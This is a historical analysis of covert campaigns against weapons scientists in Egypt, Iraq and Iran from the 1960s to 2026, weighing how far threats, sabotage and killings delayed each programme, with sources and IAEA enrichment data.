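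In February 1963 a gunman fired at Hans Kleinwächter in his car in Lörrach, near the Swiss border. The bullet went through the window and lodged in his woollen scarf, leaving him unhurt. Kleinwächter specialised in electronics, so his work was more closely related to the problem of guiding the rockets than that of the other targets.

### The arrests in Basel

Harel's fears had grown since October 1962, when an Austrian named Otto Joklik offered Israel information about his work for the Egyptian military. Joklik described plans to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt and to build two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted that either plan was feasible, and the Austrian police could not confirm that Joklik had earned a doctorate. Joklik had once tried to sell an irradiation machine that existed only as a wooden model.

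The Mossad used Joklik anyway. On 2 March 1963 he and an Israeli, Joseph Ben-Gal, met the adult children of Paul Goercke, a senior rocket engineer, in a Basel hotel. According to Riegler's reconstruction from the court's judgment, Ben-Gal told Goercke's daughter Heidi that he belonged to an organisation of former concentration camp prisoners who would stop at nothing, including murder. He said the organisation would give Goercke a chance because he was no Nazi. He told her to fly to Egypt within three days and persuade her father to quit by the end of the month, or nobody could guarantee his safety.

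The authorities were listening and arrested both men. The court convicted them of coercion but sentenced them to only two months in prison, partly because it accepted that Ben-Gal had reason to believe his country was in mortal danger. Switzerland refused to extradite them to West Germany. Because of the trial, this threat is the best-documented act in the campaign, and the evidence for it does not depend on Israeli memoirs.

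### The quarrel in Israel and with West Germany

The arrests exposed the campaign at a bad time for Israel. West Germany was secretly supplying it with weapons and had promised it a $500 million loan. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion wanted to protect this relationship. Harel detested Germany and briefed journalists against it, and Israelis read the resulting articles about death rays and shells full of bacteria. Foreign Minister Golda Meir, Harel's ally, told parliament that the West German government could not stand by while Germans once again worked to destroy Jews.

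The West German government disliked what the engineers were doing but did little about it. The constitution protected their right to travel and choose their work. Officials also feared that a special law would offend the Arab states, which might then recognise East Germany, and that Nasser would replace the West Germans with experts from the Soviet bloc.

Israel's deputy defence minister, Shimon Peres, had the defence ministry and the armed forces reassess the threat. They found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction, and judged Joklik a charlatan. Harel resigned on 25 March 1963. Oren adds that the Mossad had no analysts of its own to check its chief's alarm, and that Harel and Peres were rivals for Ben-Gurion's favour, so the reassessment was hardly disinterested. But American officials, who were outside this rivalry, agreed with Peres, saying in 1964 that one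 could count the real scientists in Egypt on one hand. If so, the programme was less dangerous than Harel thought, but each of those scientists would have been harder to replace.

The campaign also took a lot of the Mossad's time. Harel supervised it in person in Europe, while spying on Arab armies became a lower priority. At one point his agents photographed 30,000 pages in a few weeks, which tied up analysts needed elsewhere.

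The break with Bonn that Ben-Gurion feared never came, and Israel and West Germany opened diplomatic relations in 1965. Speier (1967), in *Crisis and Catharsis in the Middle East, 1965*, traces that year's crisis mainly to the German arms shipments and to Nasser's reception of East Germany's leader. Israel's public campaign over the scientists cost Harel his job, which he had not expected. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, use the campaign as an example of how releasing intelligence to pressure another government can fail or backfire.

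### What ended the programme

The engineers began leaving in large numbers only in the spring of 1964, more than a year after the bombs. By then Egypt was running out of foreign currency. Riegler reports that some salaries went unpaid and that the Egyptians tried to stop some people from leaving. Kamil quarreled with the Egyptian government over money and told the specialists to go home.

West Germany now had work for the scientists, because it had enlarged a rocket test site at Lampoldshausen and joined a European project to build a space launcher. In March 1963, Hans Globke, the state secretary in the chancellor's office, had suggested finding the scientists other jobs, since a law against their work was hardly possible. Goercke, another engineer named Walter Schuran and five technicians returned to West Germany for the good pay and conditions.

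In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, the Germans still in Cairo denied that higher salaries had lured anyone away and said that two Germans were applying for every vacancy, though they had an obvious reason to say so. The West German government may not have been consistent. In JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*, an aircraft engineer who had found a job in West German space research claimed that the government had urged technicians who wanted to come home to stay in Egypt.

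The effect of fear is harder to measure, and it did not always help Israel. In JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*, Pilz said he had no plans to return to West Germany because he did not think the authorities there could protect him. His fear was reasonable, since Krug had vanished in Munich and a gunman had shot at Kleinwächter in Lörrach. Pilz stayed until 1965, longer than the other senior engineers. Joklik, who is not a reliable source, did say that he had quit partly out of fear after Krug's disappearance.

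The rockets still did not work. The Austrian ambassador in Cairo heard in 1965 that they lacked guidance, and Riegler says they played no part in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Sirrs nevertheless attributes the programme's end mostly to the Germans' departure. According to Middle East Quarterly's review of his book (2007), he calls them the programme's "center of gravity" and thinks their repatriation and Israeli coercion brought it down. Riegler thinks sabotage mattered less than Egypt's lack of precision industry, its technical and staffing problems and its overspending.

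Egypt's aircraft programme offers a rough test of how much the attacks mattered, because it had the same government and shortages but was not their main target. By late 1961 it had finished six of a planned sixty jet trainers. Its chief engine designer, Ferdinand Brandner, halved his team in 1965 for lack of foreign currency, and in 1969 Egypt dismissed the remaining Europeans and bought Soviet fighters instead. The comparison is imperfect, since some aircraft engineers seem to have received threats too and Egypt could buy aircraft more easily than long-range missiles. Still, it suggests that the rocket programme would probably have failed even without the attacks. The job offers and unpaid salaries best explain when the senior engineers left, though the attacks may have made them more willing to accept the offers.

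### Why hired foreigners are a special case

Pilz could stop working for Egypt by letting his contract run out, whereas Heisenberg would have had to defect to stop working for Germany. A hired foreigner can leave without betraying his country, and his home government often wants him back, so an attacker can buy him out. This costs a salary and avoids harming bystanders or creating martyrs. It requires a suitable job, which West Germany could not offer in 1961 but could by 1964, and it works only on people who are there for the money or the work. Peres thought that most of the specialists were, although there were also Nazis among them whom nobody could persuade to leave.

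Foreign experts are also easier to threaten than scientists working in their own country under government guard, because their families and suppliers live abroad. Iraq's European suppliers, for example, were later threatened. But an attacker who targets people abroad commits crimes in countries whose goodwill it may need, as Israel did in West Germany and Switzerland.

Removing hired experts does little good if the employer can hire better ones. By March 1965 some Israeli officials had reached this conclusion about the Austrians on Egypt's aircraft programme. They told Austrian diplomats that Brandner's team was not worth much, that Nasser could probably find a more capable one, perhaps in East Germany, and that it seemed foolish to stop him from wasting his money.

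After Pilz left, Nasser looked for new rocket engineers, according to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*. He apparently never found a team that could finish the job. In 1967, when the last foreign rocket experts were about to leave, a report to the West German foreign ministry described the programme as over, partly because the Egyptian technicians did not know enough to continue it. Pilz, however, had always said that he was in Cairo to teach and that Egyptian engineers did the practical work under German supervision.

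## Iraq's reactor scientists and Gerald Bull's supergun, 1979–1990

Unlike Egypt, which had hired its rocket engineers one by one, Iraq bought a complete nuclear reactor from France, and French engineers came with it. Between 1979 and 1981, saboteurs blew up parts of the reactor in a French port, an unknown killer murdered an Egyptian engineer who was working on it for Iraq, and a bomb wrecked the offices of an Italian supplier. Israeli aircraft then destroyed the reactor. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that might have produced a nuclear weapon within a few years if the Gulf War had not ended it. In 1990 a gunman killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian who was building an enormous gun for Iraq, and nobody finished the gun.

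### A reactor from France

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but was considering nuclear weapons by 1971, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. It asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor, later known as Osirak, which was much less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Italy supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel.

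The CIA estimated that the reactor could make about one kilogram of plutonium a year, the French estimated four and the Israelis eight. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from international inspectors and the French technicians at the site. Reiter notes that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times.

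*Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a declassified American cable about a July 1980 meeting in Paris. A French official said that France was also irradiating the uranium fuel before shipping it, which made it useless for weapons, and that the Iraqis did not know about some of the safeguards. This secrecy made it harder for France to reassure anyone who was thinking of attacking the reactor.

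### The attacks in Europe

In April 1979, a few days before the reactor's core was due to leave for Iraq, bombs exploded in the shipyard at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, where it was waiting. The town's mayor, a former shipyard worker, blamed foreign agents on the word of his old colleagues, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Foreign agents’ blew up N-gear*. An anonymous caller claimed the attack for an unknown environmental group, but French intelligence did not believe the claim, according to a book described in Shafaq News' *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims*. The book blames Israel, as does Reiter. Israel is widely reported to have been responsible but has not admitted it.

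Time's *Attack*, published in 1981, put the delivery delay caused by the sabotage at two years. That looks too long, because press reports said the two French reactors were already at the site near Baghdad when Iranian aircraft bombed it in September 1980, and that they escaped damage. France could repair or replace what the saboteurs' bombs had broken, and it kept to the contract.

Yahya El-Meshad was an Egyptian nuclear engineer on loan to Iraq's atomic energy commission. *A Review of Recent Trends in International Terrorism and Nuclear Incidents Abroad* (Bass and Jenkins, 1983) describes him as Iraq's key technical liaison with France for installing and running the reactor. He was murdered in his Paris hotel room in June 1980, just after spending a week with the French atomic energy commission. A month later a car killed the only witness. Bass and Jenkins first call her death a hit-and-run,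 but elsewhere they say a man slapped her during a street quarrel and she fell in front of a passing car. The press speculated that the two deaths were connected. Neither case had been solved when Bass and Jenkins wrote.

The National Interest's *Israel’s Long History of Taking Out ‘Mad Scientists’* states that the Mossad killed El-Meshad and that two more engineers working for Iraq, Salman Rashid and Abd al-Rahman, were poisoned in Switzerland and France over the following weeks. Reiter says only that Israeli agents "may" have been behind the three deaths. His sources are memoirs by two Iraqi nuclear scientists, who would have known what their colleagues believed but not necessarily who killed the three men. Israel's responsibility for El-Meshad's death is therefore widely reported but less certain than its responsibility for the sabotage. None of these accounts says his death delayed the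 reactor. French engineers were doing most of the construction, and Iraq could send someone else to deal with them.

On 7 August 1980 a bomb devastated the Rome premises of SNIA-Techint, which had supplied Iraq with nuclear technology. Another exploded in France at the home of a bookseller whose only connection to the reactor was that he had the same name as a researcher who had worked on it. A previously unknown Committee for the Defense of the Islamic Revolution claimed both attacks. French scientists and companies also received telephone threats, and a caller warned one manager of trouble for him and his "qualified personnel".

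In their Georgia Tech article, Jordan and Whitlark allege that the Mossad attacked both the firm and the home of its engineer Mario Fiorelli. But Iran had its own reasons to attack Iraq's suppliers and was at war with Iraq within weeks, so the claim of responsibility could have been genuine.

The bombing does not seem to have ended Italian involvement. *Italian-Iraqi Nuclear Cooperation* (1980), a State Department cable from later that year, shows American officials still pressing Italy's prime minister not to make new deals with Iraq, especially over extracting plutonium.

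Intimidation worked better elsewhere in those years. The Swiss firm Cora Engineering stopped deliveries to Pakistan's nuclear programme after a bomb attack on an executive's home and a threat of more. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA murdered the chief engineer of the Lemoniz nuclear plant in 1981 and its technical director in 1982. The technical staff stayed away and work largely stopped. Bass and Jenkins suggest that attackers may find it easier to make such work unprofitable for a company than to change a government's policy. The French government had promised Iraq a reactor and had political reasons to deliver it, so frightening a few contractors was unlikely to stop the project.

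### The air strike

Iran's raid in September 1980 hit the staff's living quarters but hurt nobody, and France evacuated 350 of its 400 engineers and technicians. The evacuation removed far more experts from the project, at least for a time, than any of the murders or threats did.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said that it had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign technicians, whereas the British had targeted the engineers' living quarters at Peenemünde. Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly defended the strike within days and said that Israel would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

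### Iraq's secret programme

The most important research on what followed uses Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college quotes her description of Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapon as "both directionless and disorganized".

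Reiter, writing six years before her, dates the decision earlier, saying that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector from the programme whose honesty several people have challenged. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who also defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza decided that he had started to exaggerate.

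The same doubt applies to the best-known figures for the programme's growth. Reiter reports that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. *Operation Opera*, an account of the raid, quotes an insider, apparently Hamza, who gives the same later figures. The programme certainly expanded, but the seventeenfold increase in staff is not reliable enough to treat as an audited count.

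Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor helped return Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to work. Saddam's police had jailed him in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, three months after the strike, and later put him in charge of the nuclear programme.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was a ruin while Iraq worked elsewhere on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and scatter their buildings. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can create a false sense of security. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors were shocked by how much they found.

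### Did the attacks buy decisive time?

According to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed that the strike had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Former prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the strike only delayed Iraq, but just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in the Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier.

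Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best, points out that without the reactor Iraq had to enrich uranium, which raised supply and engineering problems that it had not solved by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route to a bomb was harder. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is about three times Israel's own estimate, and that France would have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. He adds that in 1991 Iraq still had no working bomb design, which it would have needed whether it used plutonium or uranium.

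Supporters of Israel's 1981 strike can fairly say that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, but this was largely because Saddam decided to invade Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq's centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994. If Saddam had waited to invade, the secret programme might have given him a weapon in the mid-1990s, and people might now blame the strike for provoking it. The State Department's intelligence branch judged in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have made it more eager to acquire a bomb.

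This argument is about the air strike, and the sabotage and murders hardly figure in it. Israel evidently did not think they had done enough, since it went on to bomb the reactor.

### Gerald Bull and Project Babylon

Gerald Bull had wanted to fire satellites into space from a gun since the 1960s, when he worked on a research project that shot projectiles to great heights. When the project was cancelled, he started a company and sold artillery to many countries, including Israel, Egypt and both sides in the Iran–Iraq War. According to the U.S. Army's *Space cannon blasts into 1960's space race*, the gun he designed for Saddam was to be 500 feet long, weigh 2,100 tons and fire payloads into orbit. The scheme, called Project Babylon, also included a smaller test gun, which he completed.

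Accounts differ on the purpose of the big gun, whose barrel was as long as a football pitch. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein’s Failed “Supergun”* reports that Bull thought it too large to be a practical weapon. Hussein Kamel said after his defection that Iraq meant to use it to blind spy satellites. According to Duns's *The Scientist Who Knew Too Much*, intelligence agencies feared that it could fire a nuclear bomb or nerve gas at any city in the Middle East. Iraq already had Scud missiles, which did not need such a barrel.

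On 22 March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his apartment in Brussels. His team was still working on the seals between sections of the barrel, which had proved faulty in the test gun. Bull had designed the supergun and run the company that ordered its parts, and no successor finished the work. Most of his staff went home to Canada.

Other setbacks soon followed Bull's death. In April British customs officers seized sections of the big gun's barrel before they were shipped to Iraq. (Intel Today's *30 Years Ago — Gerald Bull Is Assassinated in Brussels* (2020) dates the seizure to November, which is too late.) Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and lost its access to European suppliers, and the test gun was scrapped after the Gulf War. An able deputy might have solved the problem with the seals, but could not have built the big gun without a barrel. The seizure alone might have stopped Project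 Babylon even if Bull had lived, so it is impossible to say how much his murder contributed to the project's end.

The killer left $20,000 in Bull's pockets, which makes robbery unlikely. Bull's family blamed Israel, which denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*. According to Duns, intruders had broken into Bull's apartment several times and once replaced his drinking glasses with an obviously different set, and Bull told friends he felt someone was warning him. The break-ins don't show who sent the intruders, and Bull had dealt with so many governments that writers have also suspected Iran, Syria, Chile, South Africa, Britain, the United States and Iraq itself. The killer is still unknown. Intel Today's *35 Years Ago — Gerald Bull Is Assassinated in Brussels* (2025) says that rumours of a new Belgian investigation in 2003 came to nothing.

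### A state programme and a one-man project

Iraq's reactor project survived the loss of El-Meshad because the reactor's designers and builders worked for French institutions that could continue without him. After Israel destroyed the reactor, Iraq still had its own physicists and a ruler willing to pay for another attempt. Project Babylon had no comparable institution supporting it. Its staff were foreigners who could leave, like the Germans in Egypt, and Iraq had missiles it could use instead and much less reason to persist.

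The nuclear programme came to rely heavily on Jafar. His death after 1981 would probably have hurt it more than El-Meshad's did, but he worked in a police state, where foreign agents would have struggled to reach him. The men who died in Europe were easier to reach, but they were not necessarily the ones the programme needed most. Bull, however, was both easy to reach and hard to replace.

Tobey thinks killing scientists may delay a nuclear programme but will not halt it. Iraq's reactor fits that view. The supergun looks like an exception because work stopped after Bull was shot, but customs officers also seized its barrel, and the seizure is almost as likely to have ended the project.

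## Covert killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, 2007–2020

Between 2010 and 2020, attackers killed five people connected with Iran's nuclear programme and wounded a sixth. A physicist had also died in 2007, possibly by accident. Most accounts attribute the attacks to Israel, which did not admit to any of them. Unlike El-Meshad and Bull, who died in Europe while working for a foreign employer, the Iranians worked for their own government, and the attackers reached most of them on the streets of Tehran.

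At the end of 2013, Iran had almost twice as many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, as when the bombings began. But most of those killed were experts on the bomb itself, and outsiders can hardly measure Iran's progress in developing it.

### The Amad Plan and SPND

Much of what we know about the victims' work comes from documents that Israel stole in Tehran in 2018. They describe the Amad Plan, a secret project to build nuclear weapons, which Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led in the early 2000s. Iran officially ended it in 2003–2004 but kept the staff. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the project's technical committee met for eight days in August and September 2003 and split the work into a covert part and an overt part that could pass as ordinary research. Western governments regard the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND), which Fakhrizadeh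 also ran, as the project's eventual successor.

The committee was worried about losing staff years before anyone attacked them. Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist, urged his colleagues to hold on to good staff and to gather and document all their scientific work. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, another of the leaders, wanted universities linked to the Revolutionary Guards to teach the skills a weapons project would need, so that the project could later recruit from them. These measures would have made it quicker to replace anyone the programme lost, including these two men.

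### The victims

Ardeshir Hosseinpour, the first of the scientists to die, had won a military prize for his work at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant. He died in January 2007, and nobody has established how. Iranian officials said that fumes from a faulty heater killed him. Tobey (2020) writes in *Overview* that it may have been an industrial accident but notes that the death went unreported for six days. Stratfor, an American private intelligence company, blamed the Mossad. In 2014 Hosseinpour's sister blamed the Revolutionary Guards instead, saying that he had refused to work on weapons.

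On 12 January 2010 a bomb killed Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran. Other physicists knew him as a particle theorist, and opposition sources claimed the government had killed him for supporting them. The stolen documents make Israel a more likely culprit because they show why it would have wanted him dead. In the 2003 meetings, he told the committee that it had to hide its neutron research because it had no innocent explanation for the work.

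On the morning of 29 November, bombers attacked two more Amad veterans. Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer who specialised in how neutrons move through matter, died. Abbasi-Davani and his wife were injured but survived. He had worked on the neutron initiator, the part at the centre of a bomb that starts the chain reaction, and he and Shahriari had reportedly set up the detectors for a test of it. In 2011 Iran put Abbasi-Davani in charge of its atomic energy organisation. An Israeli air strike killed him in June 2025.

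Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, in front of his wife and young daughter. He was a 34-year-old postgraduate in electrical engineering, though the first reports called him a physics professor. Iran's intelligence minister insisted Rezaeinejad had nothing to do with nuclear projects. The Associated Press reported that he had studied high-voltage switches, which can set off the explosives in a warhead. Tobey writes that the head of the nuclear programme later confirmed a link.

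Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who died in a bombing in January 2012, was deputy for commerce at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. He may have been more important as a buyer than as a scientist. Attackers shot Fakhrizadeh near Tehran almost nine years later, on 27 November 2020. Iranian officials blamed Israel within hours, as Krzyzaniak (2020) recounts in *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*.

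The evidence that Israel was behind the attacks of 2010–2012 is fairly strong, though nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources. An Israeli intelligence source told Der Spiegel that Rezaeinejad's killing was the first public operation under the Mossad's new chief. Western intelligence sources told Time magazine that the Mossad had killed Ahmadi Roshan, and American officials reportedly confirmed an Israeli role in the campaign. These accounts carry more weight than Iran's accusations because they came mostly from Israel or its allies. Iran also accused the United States and Britain, which denied involvement.

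The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025, whereas Jordan and Whitlark, in their Georgia Tech article, count ten since 2007. Neither lists the names. The five clear killings plus Hosseinpour's death make six, and Physics World groups them in the same way. To reach ten, Jordan and Whitlark must have used a broader definition of who worked on the programme or of what counted as an attack. They mention that some targeted scientists died in accidents, so they may include deaths that others consider accidental.

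### Enrichment before and after

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts Iran's centrifuges and weighs its enriched uranium, so these figures are much more reliable than opinions about what the killings achieved.

| Killings | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Centrifuges installed at Natanz | 8,610 (January 2010) | 16,428 (November 2013) |
| 2010–2012 | Centrifuges in use at Natanz | 3,772 (January 2010) | 8,840 (November 2013) |
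| 2010–2012 | Uranium enriched to about 20%, total output | None (January 2010) | 277 kg (November 2013) |
| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Total enriched uranium | 2,443 kg (2 November 2020) | 2,968 kg (16 February 2021) |
| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Highest level of enrichment | About 4.5% | 20% |

Seventeen days after Alimohammadi's death, Natanz had 23 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in use, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). Less than two weeks after that count, Iran began enriching uranium to 20%. By November 2011, after three of the killings, Natanz had 37 cascades in use, according to the IAEA (2011).

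The figures for 2013 come from the Bipartisan Policy Center. By then the expansion had almost stopped. The Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* found that Iran had installed hardly any centrifuges since August, when Hassan Rouhani became president. The last killing had happened almost two years earlier, so Rouhani's negotiations with the West explain the pause much better than fear of further killings does.

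Under the nuclear deal that followed in 2015, Iran accepted a limit of 202.8 kg on its enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran broke the limit the following year. Fakhrizadeh's death made no visible difference to how fast the stock grew. It grew by about 4.9 kg a day from late August to early November 2020, based on figures in the Associated Press' *UN agency* (2020), and by about 5.0 kg a day from then until mid-February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The second period began less than four weeks before he died.

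Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* (2020) argued that the covert war had achieved nothing except to alienate ordinary Iranians. The enrichment figures support part of this, but they are a poor test of most of the killings, because only one of the five men who certainly died in attacks, Ahmadi Roshan, worked at an enrichment plant. Enrichment produces the material for a bomb, but making it explode also requires people who understand shaped explosives, fast electrical switches and neutron initiators. Shahriari's death could have set back work on the initiator by years without affecting enrichment.

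Inspectors have no comparable count of weapon designs. If no leader had ordered a bomb, the programme had plenty of time to replace a dead designer. The documents that tie the 2010 victims to weapons work mostly date from 2003 or earlier. Tobey warns that an attacker has to predict whose skills a programme will need next, which may have little to do with its scientists' past work.

The Institute for Science and International Security judges that the losses before 2025 were disruptive in the short term but manageable for Iran in the long term. This low estimate is fairly persuasive because the Institute accepts that such killings can do lasting damage, and thinks those of June 2025 did far more of it. The effect of Fakhrizadeh's death is the hardest to assess, because inspectors' reports do not cover an organiser's contacts and authority. These are difficult to replace, and he had run the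 weapons work for about twenty years.

### Stuxnet and sanctions

The killings were also one of several measures against the programme. Before the first bombing, Natanz was under attack from Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges break down. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The IAEA found in January 2010 that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, and the Institute for Science and International Security noted that the number in use had dropped from 3,936 to 3,772. The IAEA gave no cause, but the timing fits Stuxnet, and the death of a particle physicist two and a half weeks earlier could not plausibly have caused the drop.

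A confidential study circulated in American national laboratories estimated that the worm had delayed Iran by one to two years. The worm's designers also hoped to damage the engineers' confidence. One participant told the journalist David Sanger that they wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, so that the failures would "make them feel they were stupid". If that worked, it made the engineers less useful to their government without physically harming them.

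Sanctions had meanwhile made parts and materials harder to buy. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, describes covert action as a bolder and riskier step that the United States and Israel took after diplomacy, sanctions and veiled threats had achieved little. Iran might have installed more centrifuges without the killings, but nobody can work out how many it would have installed because it faced sanctions, sabotage and assassination together. The campaign did not stop enrichment from growing.

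### Guards, secrecy and recruits

Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, gave the killings much more credit, telling Ronen Bergman that they had been the most effective measure against the programme. In his view, Iran lost years to assigning bodyguards, hunting for informers and checking equipment for viruses, and many scientists left out of fear. Hayden was not defending his own operation, and he called the campaign illegal. But he had left the CIA in 2009, before the bombings, and a delay of years is hard to reconcile with the growth at Natanz, though weapons research could have been delayed that long.

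There is little evidence on how the killings affected recruitment. The Canadian journalist Paul Koring reported in 2012 that the killings had a "chilling impact" on Iranian scientists and made it harder to hire them for security research. That is plausible, especially for young people with other options. But nobody has published figures for resignations or refusals, and people who quietly avoided the work would be hard to count.

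Some of the victims' closest colleagues stayed in the field. Shahriari's co-authors Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi were still working in nuclear engineering when Israel killed them in June 2025. Abbasi-Davani, who had nearly died himself, said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. The eleven senior scientists whom Israel named after those attacks had an average age of 60. This could mean that fewer young people had joined, or that Israel had picked the most experienced.

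Iran's leaders presented the dead as martyrs, and in 2014 a museum in Tehran displayed the wrecked cars in which four of them had died. Officials also used the killings to criticize the IAEA. In a speech to the agency in September 2011, Abbasi-Davani complained that sanctions documents had listed scientists' names and addresses, and demanded that the agency "clear its name" of helping the killers. His own name had been on a UN sanctions list since 2007. The complaint gave Iran an argument for hiding its staff, although an intelligence service able to attack people in Tehran would probably not have needed the list.

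Tobey thought this was one of the main dangers of killing scientists, because inspectors need to know which scientists do what and to talk to them. In December 2011 the Associated Press reported that Iran had acknowledged Asghar Hashemitabar, a detonation expert, as part of its nuclear programme but would not let the IAEA question him. Iran had other reasons to keep him away from inspectors, and fear for his life was at least a convenient excuse.

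### Retaliation and trials

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in 2011 that his country would not retaliate. But according to Time magazine, Iran organised up to 20 hurried attacks on Israeli diplomatic missions around the world in 2012, all of which failed. Israeli diplomats abroad were easier to reach than Israel's weapons scientists.

Iran looked for the killers' local helpers. In January 2011 it announced ten arrests over Alimohammadi's death, and in May 2012 it executed one man, Majid Jamali Fashi. It then announced 14 more arrests, and state television broadcast the confessions of 12 suspects. These confessions are poor evidence. Maziyar Ebrahimi, whom Iranian media had named as one of the killers, later cleared his name and told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. But Western intelligence officials told Time that Fashi's confession was genuine and that Iran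 had broken up two spy rings backed by the Mossad. The arrests therefore probably caught both real agents and innocent people.

The campaign reportedly stopped in 2013 because the Obama administration, which was negotiating with Iran, pressed Israel to end it. Mossad officials had also reportedly decided that the attacks put valuable agents in Iran at too much risk. The agents' new task was to look for Iranian breaches of the nuclear agreements.

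### The law of December 2020

On 2 December 2020, five days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law to expand the nuclear programme. The law required the atomic energy organisation to produce and store at least 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year, according to the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. It also required the government to restrict inspections if Iran did not get relief from oil and banking sanctions. The Guardian Council, which approves or vetoes laws, extended the deadline for relief from one month to two, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

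The dispute behind the law was about American sanctions, and the killing did not create it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says only that the killing "likely accelerated the legislation". Rouhani opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy. Crisis Group quotes him as saying that Iran was already stronger in enrichment than in any other year, a claim that suited his argument that the programme needed no such push. The head of the atomic energy organisation complained that parliament had provided no money, and at the end of December Esfandiari (2020), in *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law*, reported that the government was delaying implementation.

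The law came into force on 25 December 2020, according to Iran's own account in the IAEA's *Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests*. Ten days later, on 4 January 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow, its underground plant near Qom. Uranium for bombs is usually enriched to about 90%, but most of the work needed to reach that level is already done at 20%. By mid-February Iran had 17.6 kg of uranium enriched to 20%.

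Iran also told the IAEA that it would stop several inspection measures on 23 February, including the broader access it had allowed under the Additional Protocol. The agency's director flew to Tehran and negotiated a temporary arrangement for essential monitoring to continue for up to three months. If the killing was decisive in parliament, Israel had removed the head of Iran's weapons work but had also caused Iran to produce more highly enriched uranium and allow fewer inspections. Parliament might have passed the law a few weeks later anyway, since the sanctions were still in place.

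## Open attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists, 2025–2026

In the ten years to 2020, attackers killed five people connected with Iran's nuclear programme, and no government admitted responsibility. Early on 13 June 2025, Israel killed nine more in Tehran, and its army then published their names. The killings, codenamed Operation Narnia, began a twelve-day war in which Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's enrichment plants. In a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, Israel also targeted less prominent researchers and bombed university departments.

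American intelligence agencies estimated that the first war added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and that the second added nothing. The estimates do not separate the effect of killing scientists from that of wrecking plants, so people still disagree about whether Iran lost skills it cannot easily replace.

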